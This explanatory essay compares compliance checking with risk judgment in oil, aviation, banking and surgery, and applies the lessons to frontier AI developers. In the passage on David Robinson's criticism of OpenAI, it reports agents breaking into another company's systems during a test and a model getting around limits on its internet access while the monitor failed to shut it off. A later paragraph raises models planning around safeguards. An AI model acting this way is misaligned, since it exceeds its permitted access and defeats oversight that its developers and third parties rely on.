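# Organizational designs that keep risk judgment alive alongside compliance

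## What compliance checks and what risk judgment adds

Organizations whose failures can do great damage, such as oil companies, airlines and banks, control that danger in two ways. They write rules and check that people follow them, and they rely on experienced people to notice trouble the rules do not cover. Both activities are called safety or risk management, and often the same staff do both, so an organization can let one weaken without noticing.

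Compliance means checking that people have followed stated rules and procedures. Risk judgment means deciding how dangerous something is and whether to go ahead, including when no rule settles the matter. Every hazardous industry has had to work out how to preserve risk judgment alongside compliance. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem. They have written their own safety frameworks and test their models for dangerous abilities.

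Suppose a developer has a rule that no model goes on sale until staff have tested whether it can help someone break into a computer network. An engineer runs the test, the model fails to break in, and the engineer records the date, model version and score on a form. A compliance officer confirms that the form was completed and signed before the release date, so the developer has followed its rule. A reviewer reading the same form asks whether the tested version had the tools that the released one will have. The engineer tested a model that could only write text, but customers will get one that can search the web, run code and try again after an error. The form is accurate, but the developer can learn little from the score about the product it is about to sell.

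The developer should probably add a line about tools to the form. But the next gap will be somewhere else, perhaps in a time limit that applied in the test and will not apply to customers, and someone will again have to notice it before the form has a line for it. The reviewer also has to decide whether the gap matters enough to delay the release, and may reasonably decide that it does not.

Paper compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement in documents without doing the thinking behind it. The engineer in the example may have acted in good faith, but it would clearly be paper compliance if the whole team knew that the test no longer resembled the product and filled in the form anyway. Cheryl MacKenzie, who investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told ISHN, a safety trade magazine, that compliance "isn't a paper exercise and it isn't a fixed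 target". She reasoned that technology, the workforce and working conditions keep changing, so a check that fitted last year's operation may not fit this year's.

### Why the form tends to win

A missing form is easy to find because it has a date and an owner, so an auditor can discover the gap years later and ask who was responsible. Poor judgment is harder to detect. Most poor judgments do no harm because the danger happens not to materialise, and when an accident does follow, investigators may never trace it to a question that somebody failed to ask. Good judgment is nearly as hard to see. If the reviewer delays the release and the tools turn out to have been dangerous, everyone sees the delay but not the break-in it prevented. Staff who are short of time will therefore finish the forms first, and managers will assess them by counting the forms.

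Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who has long studied industrial disasters, compares catastrophic industrial risk with the 2008 financial crisis, in which risky decisions paid off for the people who made them long before the losses arrived. The comparison appears in a working paper whose abstract is included in Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*. As one remedy, Hopkins supports tying managers' bonuses to measures of safety, but he warns that managers may then focus on improving the measurements rather than safety itself.

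The oil industry customarily measured safety by the rate of personal injuries, such as slips, trips, falls and crushed fingers. These happen often enough to compare from year to year, whereas a site may go decades without an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Regulatory Approaches to Offshore Oil and Gas Safety* (2010), Don Holstrom, who led the federal investigation, said the industry's reliance on injury rates had given "a false picture" of the systems that prevent catastrophes. The agency had asked the industry to develop separate indicators for major accidents and to build them into performance contracts and bonuses. Five years after the Texas City explosion, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico.

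### The managers' visit to the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well and the drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded, killing eleven people. About seven hours before the blowout, four senior managers had landed on the rig by helicopter for what the companies called a management visibility tour. Two were from BP and two from Transocean, the rig's owner. Hopkins studied the tour in *Management walk-arounds* (2011). He worked mainly from the transcript of the official inquiry, according to a long extract in Pipeliner's *Keynote speech to put safety on the agenda*. All four visitors had been drilling engineers or rig managers, so they understood the work going on around them.

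A major purpose of the tour was to emphasise safety, and the managers also wanted to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone working time. Hopkins recounts in Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety* that one of them knew of a trip hazard on another rig and wanted to see whether this rig had it too. Both companies were running campaigns against hand injuries, so the visitors asked people about hand protection, but they did not ask how the crew was controlling the risk of a blowout.

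The crew was preparing to leave the well. While a rig is drilling, a column of heavy mud in the well holds back the oil and gas in the rock. The crew would replace much of this mud with lighter seawater before leaving, so the cement at the bottom would have to do more to hold the oil and gas back. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, describes the test that was supposed to show whether it could. In a negative-pressure test, the crew lets the pressure out of the well, closes the pipe and watches. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is sound and climbs if something is leaking in. This was the only test performed at Macondo that would have checked the cement at the bottom, because that morning BP had sent home a contractor's team that could have evaluated the cement by other means.

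The crew began at five in the afternoon and could not get the pressure below 266 pounds per square inch (psi). When they closed the pipe, the pressure jumped to 1,262 psi. Around then, the touring managers entered the driller's shack, which was crowded with two shifts changing over, and at least one member of the party could tell that the crew was having a "little bit of a problem". The tour moved on, but Transocean's senior man on the rig, who had been escorting the visitors, stayed behind and ordered the crew to tighten a leaking seal. The crew then brought the pressure down to zero twice, but it rose again each time, first to at least 773 psi and then to 1,400 psi.

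One supervisor attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which mud above the seal pressed on it and raised the pressure in the pipe. A trainee could not recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing. A BP supervisor then insisted on repeating the test on a different pipe, apparently because BP had named that pipe in its permit application to the regulator. Nothing flowed from it for thirty minutes, which met the criteria for a pass. The pressure in the first pipe was still 1,400, although both pipes ran to the same place in the well and should have shown the same pressure. As far as the Commission could establish, nobody on the rig reconciled the two readings. At eight o'clock BP's supervisors, in consultation with the crew, declared the test a success. On the evidence available to the Commission, only a leak into the well could have produced the 1,400 reading.

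That second test was compliant because the crew ran it on the pipe named in the permit application and the result met the criteria. Risk judgment would have started with the disagreement between the two gauges. That afternoon, a BP supervisor had shown one of the visitors, BP executive Pat O'Bryan, the chart from an earlier test. In that test, the crew had pumped pressure into the well and seen it hold steady for half an hour. O'Bryan remarked that things looked good. The earlier test showed that the steel casing did not leak outward, but it could not show whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas from coming in.

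Hopkins believes that the visitors, had they attended to the well, "would almost certainly have recognised the warning signs for what they were" and stopped the work. The record does not support that much confidence. The tour left the shack before the second and third attempts, so the visitors missed the most telling readings, and several trained people who did see them accepted a wrong explanation. According to an account in Quality Digest, the visitors heard that the trouble was "no big deal" and asked nothing further, but the account also places the visit on the wrong day. Hopkins's view of where the managers' attention went is better supported. They sampled details, as he thinks senior managers should, but focused more on the condition of the workplace than on what people were doing in it, and more on everyday hazards than on the one that could destroy the rig.

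Their habits matched what their companies measured. Holstrom told the 2010 hearing that the performance contracts, reward schemes and main safety metrics on the Deepwater Horizon had focused on personal safety. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the agency's later finding that trade associations and U.S. regulators had largely judged offshore safety in the same way. Investigators thought that prompt checks on critical equipment, and the crew's response when a well began to behave abnormally, would have been better indicators. Hopkins advised the agency on this investigation, so his findings and the agency's are not fully independent.

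BP changed its plan for leaving the well several times in the last two weeks, and an early version had no negative-pressure test. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had put these changes through a formal risk assessment, so it would be wrong to conclude that the rig had too much procedure. Hopkins, who faults the visitors for what they failed to ask, also argues that people making decisions on the spot need rules to guide them.

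### Where the two sit in an organization

Large companies commonly divide this work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised in 2020. Compliance & Ethics' *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* describes the original division. Operational managers form the first line and own the risks their work creates. Risk management and compliance departments form the second line and oversee the first. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that the organization's controls work.

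In the invented example, the team that built the model and ran the test belongs to the first line. The compliance officer who checked the form and the reviewer who asked about tools belong to the second. An internal auditor would later examine whether all of them had done their jobs, and would report to the board rather than to the executives who wanted the release.

The 2020 revision made the boundaries less strict. IIA (2020) places operational leaders and the heads of risk and compliance under management, in first- and second-line roles, and keeps internal audit separate as the third line. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' account of the guidance, management may blend or separate the first two roles and may bring in specialists to give the first line "complementary expertise, support, monitoring and challenge". A junior employee with a list can monitor whether forms arrive, but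 challenging the engineer's test requires understanding it and having enough standing to hold up a release. A company can therefore match the IIA's diagram even if the people in its second line only monitor.

The third line has a similar choice to make. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what an internal auditor might examine at an AI developer. Few developers appeared to have assurance this broad at the time, and the paper found little evidence that outside checks went beyond particular technical claims to how a company governs itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk processes are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets signatories decide how to arrange this.

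Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. An audit of the model could ask whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model behaves, which is a more general form of the reviewer's question about tools. They rate this audit as the most direct, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of governance, which look at who may decide what and how staff raise concerns with their superiors, cost little and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues argue for combining the levels, but a company that wants the cheapest assurance has an obvious reason to audit only its governance. That audit could confirm that the right committee approved the release without establishing whether the committee had seen a test of the right product.

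Banking and the safety-critical industries have produced five designs meant to keep judgment in the process. A challenge function consists of people outside the team that owns a decision, who test the decision and press for changes. In a safety case, the developer or operator presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Protected dissent gives staff a formal way to disagree with a safety decision, requires someone to answer them and forbids retaliation. Under reviewer rotation, the organization replaces the reviewers of a unit or product after a fixed period. In outcome-focused review, supervisors examine an organization's actual risks and results, whereas conventional inspections check whether its procedures are complete.

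## Four views of what keeps risk judgment alive

Suppose nobody at the invented developer had asked about the tools, and the company had sold the model based on the engineer's test. People disagree about what causes such failures. Some would say the team that built the model should never have judged it alone. Others would blame the form, which required a score instead of the reasons for believing the product was safe. A third group would suspect that an engineer knew about the gap and kept quiet, and a fourth that the company's supervisors had only ever asked for completed forms. Many people hold more than one of these views, but a company with a limited budget and a release date has to decide which to act on first.

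### Independence

The people who build a product have usually put months into it, and their pay and standing may depend on its release. Even if they are honest, they can read an ambiguous result as a good one. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank supervisors paid more attention to the chief risk officer, the executive who heads the second line, and began recommending the three lines model. They also ask banks for "effective challenge," which means criticism from informed people who have no stake in the decision and enough influence to change it.

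Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the argument to AI companies. A board's outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on executives for information, so they cannot easily discover that a safety process has stopped working. Schuett thinks they need an independent ally inside the company, and he gives that role to internal audit. The board can act on the auditors' reports, replacing the chief executive if necessary. He also distinguishes a compliance audit, which checks the company against laws and standards, from a risk audit, which looks for dangers nobody has listed and might have turned up the missing tools.

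Outside auditors are even more independent, but Schuett would use them only as a supplement. They may lack context, the company may not trust them with unreleased research, and they see the company at only one point in time. Gomez and colleagues treat this as a trade-off. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets, but their loyalty is more open to doubt, so a developer might put an insider in charge and bring in outside specialists, with different levels of access.

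Schuett acknowledges weaknesses in the three lines model and found no good study showing that it reduces risk. Second-line staff can work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they adopt those colleagues' appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge an engineer, and they may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. With several layers of control, everyone can assume that someone else is handling the problem. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that senior management can capture the auditors and that the benefits depend on whether particular individuals can spot a practice that does not work.

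He answers that these faults come mostly from how a company sets up the model and whom it hires. He may be right, but his answer implies that adopting the model guarantees little.

### Burden of proof

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, wanted operators to show that their installations were safe. Under a detailed rulebook, the regulator has to anticipate the dangers, and a company that has met every rule can assume it has thought enough about safety. Cullen wanted companies, rather than the regulator, to be responsible for dangers the rules missed. He saw the operator's demonstration of safety, called a safety case, as mainly a way for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a way to satisfy the regulator.

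Advocates of safety cases for AI think the argument applies more strongly to their industry. A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does, and new abilities can appear that neither expected. A list of required tests will probably be out of date by the time people agree on it.

A safety case would have required more of the invented developer than the form did. The company would have to claim that customers could not use its model to break into a network, offer the failed attempt as evidence, and explain why a test without tools is evidence about a product that has them. Its explanation might be poor, but a critic could find it and attack it. Practitioners call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater, and the author has to answer it or accept it openly.

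Shifting the burden of proof to the developer also changes the default. Under a checklist, someone who wants to stop a release has to find a requirement that the developer missed. If the developer carries the burden, weak evidence is reason enough to wait. This matters most for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, where a regulator could search indefinitely without finding a breach.

Advocates accept that whoever writes a safety case wants to conclude that the system is safe. A company can choose the evidence that suits it or pay a consultant to write the argument, in which case its own engineers may think no harder than they did for the form. Most advocates therefore also want an independent reader, which brings their view close to Schuett's.

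The arguments also get harder to make as models improve. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have relied heavily on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the model has that ability, the developer must argue that its safeguards will hold, even though the filters that block harmful requests let some through. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for systems far more capable than people. An advocate would reply that a company that can't make the argument needs to know that before it builds the system.

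### Voice

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, starts lower in the organization, with the nurse or engineer who sees a problem before any manager does. In *The Fearless Organization* (2018), she explains that staying silent protects this person immediately and almost certainly, while speaking up may help the organization, but only later and only if someone listens. Most people will therefore keep quiet even if nobody has threatened them.

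Edmondson's remedy is psychological safety, a shared belief that people can ask questions, admit mistakes and raise worries without being punished or humiliated. Managers build it by saying openly how uncertain the work is, asking staff what they have noticed and responding well to bad news. She thinks candour must be combined with demanding standards. At the invented developer, she would ask whether the engineer had noticed the missing tools and what had happened to the last person who held up a release.

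David Robinson also blames culture, though his complaint is different. *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on October 3, 2026. In three and a half years at the company, Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He concluded that better rules would not be enough.

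Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, reproduced in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he concedes that this worked well for chatbots. He thinks it is no longer good enough for agents, which take actions in the world, because learning by trial and error guarantees that some trials will go wrong. He cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and a later failure during training. In the later failure, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a model got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model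 off automatically as intended.

Robinson wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also thinks they need new science to make sure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. He says he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of aircraft or nuclear reactors, or on the stability of the financial system. Such people would bring the habit of redundancy. He told NPR that an airline mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other safeguards keep the mistake from causing a disaster. He would like government to make that kind of protection an expectation for AI.

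Edmondson believes the necessary knowledge is often already in the organization. Robinson says much of it was never there, and he puts more weight on speed and over-confidence than on fear. His call for new science before companies build much more capable systems is closer to the burden-of-proof view. He comes nearest to Edmondson in explaining why he left. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible. An employee in that position may be able to speak up safely but see no point in doing so. A ban on retaliation would not solve that problem, but requiring the company to respond to concerns might.

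Fear may have played a part elsewhere in the company. The day before the essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that he thought the kind of information involved was crucial to whether such a damaging step was justified. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but staff who do not know them may still become more careful about what they say.

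Achiam also responded to Robinson's essay, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his AI newsletter, thezvi. Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. He added that Robinson had not come to the work with fixed opinions about human extinction.

Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's safety culture is broken, and thinks that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way if they do not share its purpose. But he rejects Robinson's claim that the need for outside expertise is new, because a company has to prepare for the systems it is about to build as well as those it has. He also thinks that Robinson's remedy, the practices of airports and power stations, would deal with ordinary accidents but would not be enough for a system more intelligent than the people guarding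 it. Mowshowitz describes Robinson as not very worried about existential risk, but Robinson said in the NPR interview that losing control of AI systems was among the things that worried him most.

Miles Brundage regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He accepts learning from real use when there is no other way to learn, but he objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the practice as a great success, arguing that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company found this out through iterative deployment. In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI responded that it is working more with external evaluators, improving its monitoring during training, and pausing training or holding back models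 when it needs to slow down.

A columnist in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* found Robinson a useful witness because he went to OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, but suspected that anyone who spends three years in a company takes on some of its assumptions. Advocates of independence would say the same about every insider, including those who speak up.

### Results

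A bank that holds long-term bonds loses money on them when interest rates rise. To find out whether the bank has this risk under control, an examiner can ask for the policy, check that the board approved it this year and read the minutes of the committee that monitors it. Or the examiner can work out how much the bank would lose if rates rose by three percentage points, and ask what it would do if depositors withdrew their money in the same month. Banks prepare for the examination they expect, so if examiners always ask for the policy, the bank will hire people who write good policies.

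Advocates of outcome-focused supervision want examiners to focus on the second kind of question. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for this in the United States. In 2025 the Federal Reserve instructed its examiners to put a bank's material financial risks first and not to be distracted by procedures and documents that posed no such risk. Under the same principle, a supervisor of the invented developer would set the form aside and try to break into a test network using the model with all the tools that customers will get.

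The wording of the instruction allows for procedures that matter. A bank that can't reliably record its trades is in danger even if it made money last year, and an examiner has to decide which failings pose this kind of danger. The approach therefore needs supervisors with good judgment, and it gives them more discretion than a list would. Banks also have an interest in the argument, because fewer findings about paperwork would save them money.

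Results can also arrive too late, as the losses of 2008 did, so sensible advocates estimate what the bank could lose before it loses the money. That estimate then becomes a measure the bank can work on improving, so Hopkins's warning about safety bonuses applies to it.

### Where the views part

Advocates of independence need to show that a challenger changes what a company does as well as what it writes down. Researchers could compare decisions before and after a challenge and count how many the company altered, delayed or dropped. The same records could show whether challengers miss more risks because they know the work less well than the team would miss because of its own bias.

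If writing a safety case makes authors find dangers rather than only defend a decision already made, engineers should change designs because of problems they discovered while writing, and some cases should end with the company deciding not to go ahead. If almost every case reaches the answer its author wanted, and outside readers keep finding flaws, the authors have probably done little more thinking than a checklist would have required.

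After a failure, investigators can often establish who knew what beforehand. If people knew and kept quiet, Edmondson's diagnosis is right and the company should look at what happens to those who speak. If they spoke and nobody acted, protecting them will achieve little unless someone has a duty to answer them or the power to stop the work. If nobody knew, the company lacked either the expertise Robinson wants to hire or any obligation to look for risks. Most organizations will have failures of all these kinds, so what matters is how common each one is.

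For supervisors, the test is which kind of record better predicts failure. Researchers could compare institutions that later failed with those that did not, and check whether the procedural findings on file or the estimates of actual risk had distinguished the two groups, and how early. Catastrophes are rare, so some industries may have too few failures to settle the question.

Robinson and Mowshowitz have a narrower disagreement, which incident reports from AI developers could help resolve. A nuclear engineer would recognise a fault such as a monitor that raises an alarm but fails to cut off the system. If most incidents are like that, people from aviation and nuclear power could prevent many of them. But their experience is with machines that do not plan, so it will help less if a growing share of incidents involve models that work out how the safeguards operate and plan around them.

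## When fixed rules do better than judgment

The case for fixed rules is that judgment often fails, whereas all four views assume that an organization becomes safer when its people use more of it. People who are behind schedule can persuade themselves that a risk is acceptable, and a rule written months earlier by someone with no schedule to meet may stop them. *Labour inspection and its impact* (2013), an article in the journal Safety Science Monitor, reports that five of the seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl disaster departed from written procedures. Counts like this can mislead, because investigators look for broken rules after an accident and seldom count the ones people break when nothing happens.

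### Rules under pressure

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who studied the Deepwater Horizon tour, is a leading defender of rules. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), he treats the two approaches as complementary, but thinks that telling people to manage risk gives them little help when they have to act. He therefore argues that companies should turn risk assessments into rules wherever they can. He would extend this to design and investment decisions, though he recognises that this is more controversial.

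*Rules*, Craig Marriot's blog post for a mine-safety journal, gives an example from a store for plutonium-contaminated waste. Only a limited amount of this material can safely sit in a given area. A worker moving containers cannot calculate the limit on the spot, so specialists work it out beforehand and tell the worker how many containers may go in a stack. The specialists still exercise judgment, but earlier and with more time and knowledge than the worker would have.

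Hopkins developed his argument in a 2008 book on the Texas City refinery explosion. He thought BP had left too much to risk assessments by local staff, who were under pressure to justify what the refinery wanted to do and often weren't competent to assess it. Peter Webb (2009), in *Prescription*, drew the opposite lesson from much of the same evidence. Webb, who worked for the plastics maker Basell, focused on a decision about where to put a trailer.

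All 15 people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary wooden trailers. In September 2004 a project manager wanted to place one of these trailers, for contractors, next to the unit that later exploded. The refinery's checklist required specialists to analyse the risk if a trailer would be less than 350 feet from any process unit. The team that met to approve the trailer included operators, a safety specialist and two union representatives, but nobody from the unit next door. They correctly recorded that the trailer would be closer than 350 feet. The engineer leading the meeting then filled in a different form, wrongly believing it was the required analysis. The trailer was placed less than 150 feet from the unit.

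The team remembered a death at another BP site and worried that a forklift truck might hit someone walking from the trailer, so they recommended that the refinery consider closing a road. They did not discuss explosions, although the unit's venting system had had eight serious incidents in ten years.

Webb blames an attitude in which people aimed to complete the procedure and lost sight of the danger. An instrument technician with no training in where to place trailers had told managers that the unit was in poor repair and the trailers were too close. One manager checked that the paperwork existed and then told the technician that the matter was "out of his hands", although the manager had the authority to move the trailers.

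The 350-foot distance was also too short. It came from a 1995 company workbook and was based on the belief that trailers tend to roll in a blast, which protects the people inside. The trailers at Texas City could not roll because the refinery had tied them down against hurricanes. A summer student pointed this out in 1995, but apparently nobody acted on it. Eleven of the 22 people in the contractors' trailer died. Webb estimates that five or six would have died even at 350 feet, so he rejects Hopkins's claim that enforcing the distance would probably have prevented all the deaths.

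Webb's own figures still support Hopkins, since they imply that a crude rule would have done better than the expert calculation available to the refinery. A flat ban on trailers within 350 feet would have saved about half of those who died in that trailer. The specialist analysis that the team skipped would have saved nobody, because the workbook's method predicted no deaths where the trailer stood. The technician's judgment was better than either, but he had no power to act on it.

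Even if Hopkins is right, someone still has to decide whether a rule applies, and the pressure that distorts risk assessments can distort that decision too. The company's standard for venting systems banned new stacks that released material straight into the air, and required the refinery to replace old ones when it made major modifications. In 1997 the refinery replaced the whole drum and stack on the unit that later exploded, but managers called this a "replacement in kind" and so kept the open vent. Hopkins believes that a rule-based approach would most likely have averted the disaster. Webb replies that the refinery had a rule and did not follow it.

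BP later used a similar argument against the U.S. workplace safety regulator, which in 2009 proposed a further $87 million in fines over Texas City. Part of the dispute concerned a performance standard for relief valves. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) reports that BP called the standard only a recommended practice and said that the existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it. Hopkins therefore wants a general legal duty behind the rules, requiring companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company could not satisfy that duty by showing that no rule exactly covered its case.

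Rules also need maintenance. Webb describes research by Mathilde Bourrier, who spent three to five months at each of four French and American nuclear plants. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers followed procedures word for word. When a procedure did not fit, they referred it at once to an engineer who could change it, and the plant employed as many of these engineers as maintenance foremen. At Bugey in France, workers with long apprenticeships adapted the procedures informally. Bourrier found no statistically significant difference in performance between the plants, though four are too few to reveal a modest one. Diablo Canyon's arrangement was so expensive that the plant had begun to reorganise it. In *Working to rule or working safely?*, a review of research on safety rules, Hale and Borys (2013) also put monitoring and changing the rules at the centre of managing them.

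### Paperwork that protects its author

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubts for a different reason that companies can restore judgment by redesigning their procedures. LSE's *The risk management of everything* summarises a lecture in which he argues that organizations increasingly manage risk defensively. Besides the danger itself, they face what he calls secondary risk, the danger to their own reputation if something goes wrong. In *Risky business*, Power points out that almost anything can damage a reputation, so an organization that tries to control this risk will end up trying to manage everything.

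*Organized Uncertainty* extends the argument. Risk management creates a demand for evidence that people have acted, and that evidence creates a new reputational risk because critics can examine it later. People naturally respond by producing more evidence and writing it more carefully.

Suppose the invented AI developer responds to its faulty test by requiring a reviewer to write a personal opinion before each release. The reviewer knows that lawyers will read the opinion after an accident. "I think this is probably fine" may be an honest judgment, but it would look bad in court. It is safer to write "The information provided did not reveal any material concerns," followed by a list of qualifications. Other reviewers copy the wording, and within a year the company has a template. Even a safety case can become a formality, as the British air force's safety case for its Nimrod aircraft did.

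*Is risk management dangerous?*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, quotes Power as favouring a proportionate response to honest, reasonable decisions that prove wrong. He does not conclude that fixed rules should take over. If he is right about proportionate responses, changing what happens to reviewers after a mistake would do more for judgment than changing the form they complete.

Power's argument is easier to illustrate than to measure. If he is right, written opinions will become more alike and more heavily qualified after an organization punishes someone for a bad one, and researchers could check this by comparing documents from before and after. In *Artefacts of risk management* (2016), Power also writes that people who work with these documents sometimes resist the pull towards what an auditor can check and sometimes give in to it. A company should therefore expect some paperwork from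 any of the five designs, and look at whether decisions change as well.

### Formulas against experts

Hopkins's claim about pressure is related to an older, better-tested one. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared how well experts and simple formulas make the same predictions, such as whether a patient has a particular illness or whether a prisoner will reoffend. The experts weigh the facts in their heads, while the formulas give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results.

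William Grove and colleagues combined 136 of these comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts had more experience, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

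These experts did worse than the formulas even without being put under pressure. One likely reason is that a person may give the same fact more weight on one day than another, whereas a formula always treats it the same way. The studies suggest that rules can have an advantage even without production pressure, though they do not directly test what Hopkins says about it.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that when experts are free to overrule a formula, they worsen more predictions than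 they improve.

A formula of this kind needs many past cases with known outcomes. Prisons and hospitals have thousands, but a refinery deciding where to put a trailer has very few, which is partly why the 350-foot distance could stay wrong for ten years.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery is a test of how rules work for skilled people under time pressure. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Some items were plain checks, such as whether the patient had received antibiotics. Others made people talk, by having team members introduce themselves and the surgeon describe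 what might go wrong.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent.

In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after. Each period covered more than 100,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Both changes could be due to chance. The checklists may have modestly reduced deaths, but the results rule out a reduction close to the halving at the eight hospitals.

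Several things may explain the gap. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to its results, and staff knew researchers were watching. Deaths fell most in the poorer hospitals, where more patients had been dying to begin with. In the four richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist required, and three months may have been too short for teams to learn to use it well.

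Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, offered another explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought the teams had probably not really used the checklist. The very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. If Leape is right, the requirement produced compliance on paper, and the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist more than the effect of using one.

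A later trial gives him some support. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist, which makes it less likely that any improvement was a coincidence. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. However, the staff knew when they had started using the checklist, and hospitals that volunteer for a trial may be keener to use it than hospitals across a whole province.

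The checklist's successes depend partly on judgment, because some of its rules work by getting people to think and speak, such as the item that makes the surgeon describe the likely difficulties. According to the Bristol Inquiry's *Risk Regulation, Management*, a paper for the inquiry, which investigated children's heart surgery at an English hospital, favoured openness and scrutiny by colleagues over outside rules for controlling errors of professional judgment. A well-used checklist can provide some of that scrutiny. The Ontario result suggests that a government can require the checklist much more easily than the conversation it is meant to prompt.

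### Where inspectors look

The best experimental evidence for discretion comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as its rules required, so officials chose where to go. This leaves room for favouritism and neglect, which a fixed schedule might reduce. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested such a schedule with the regulator's help. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

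The researchers randomly selected some of the plants and raised their inspections to the prescribed minimum, assigning the extra visits at random. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were about five times the legal limit, and they found that compliance rose only slightly.

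Before the extra inspections, the inspectors had concentrated on the plants they suspected. They visited half the plants less than once a year, while a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. Most of the extra inspections therefore went to plants where there was less to find. The researchers built a statistical model of the regulator's behaviour from records of its 10,000 interactions with the plants, and estimated that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

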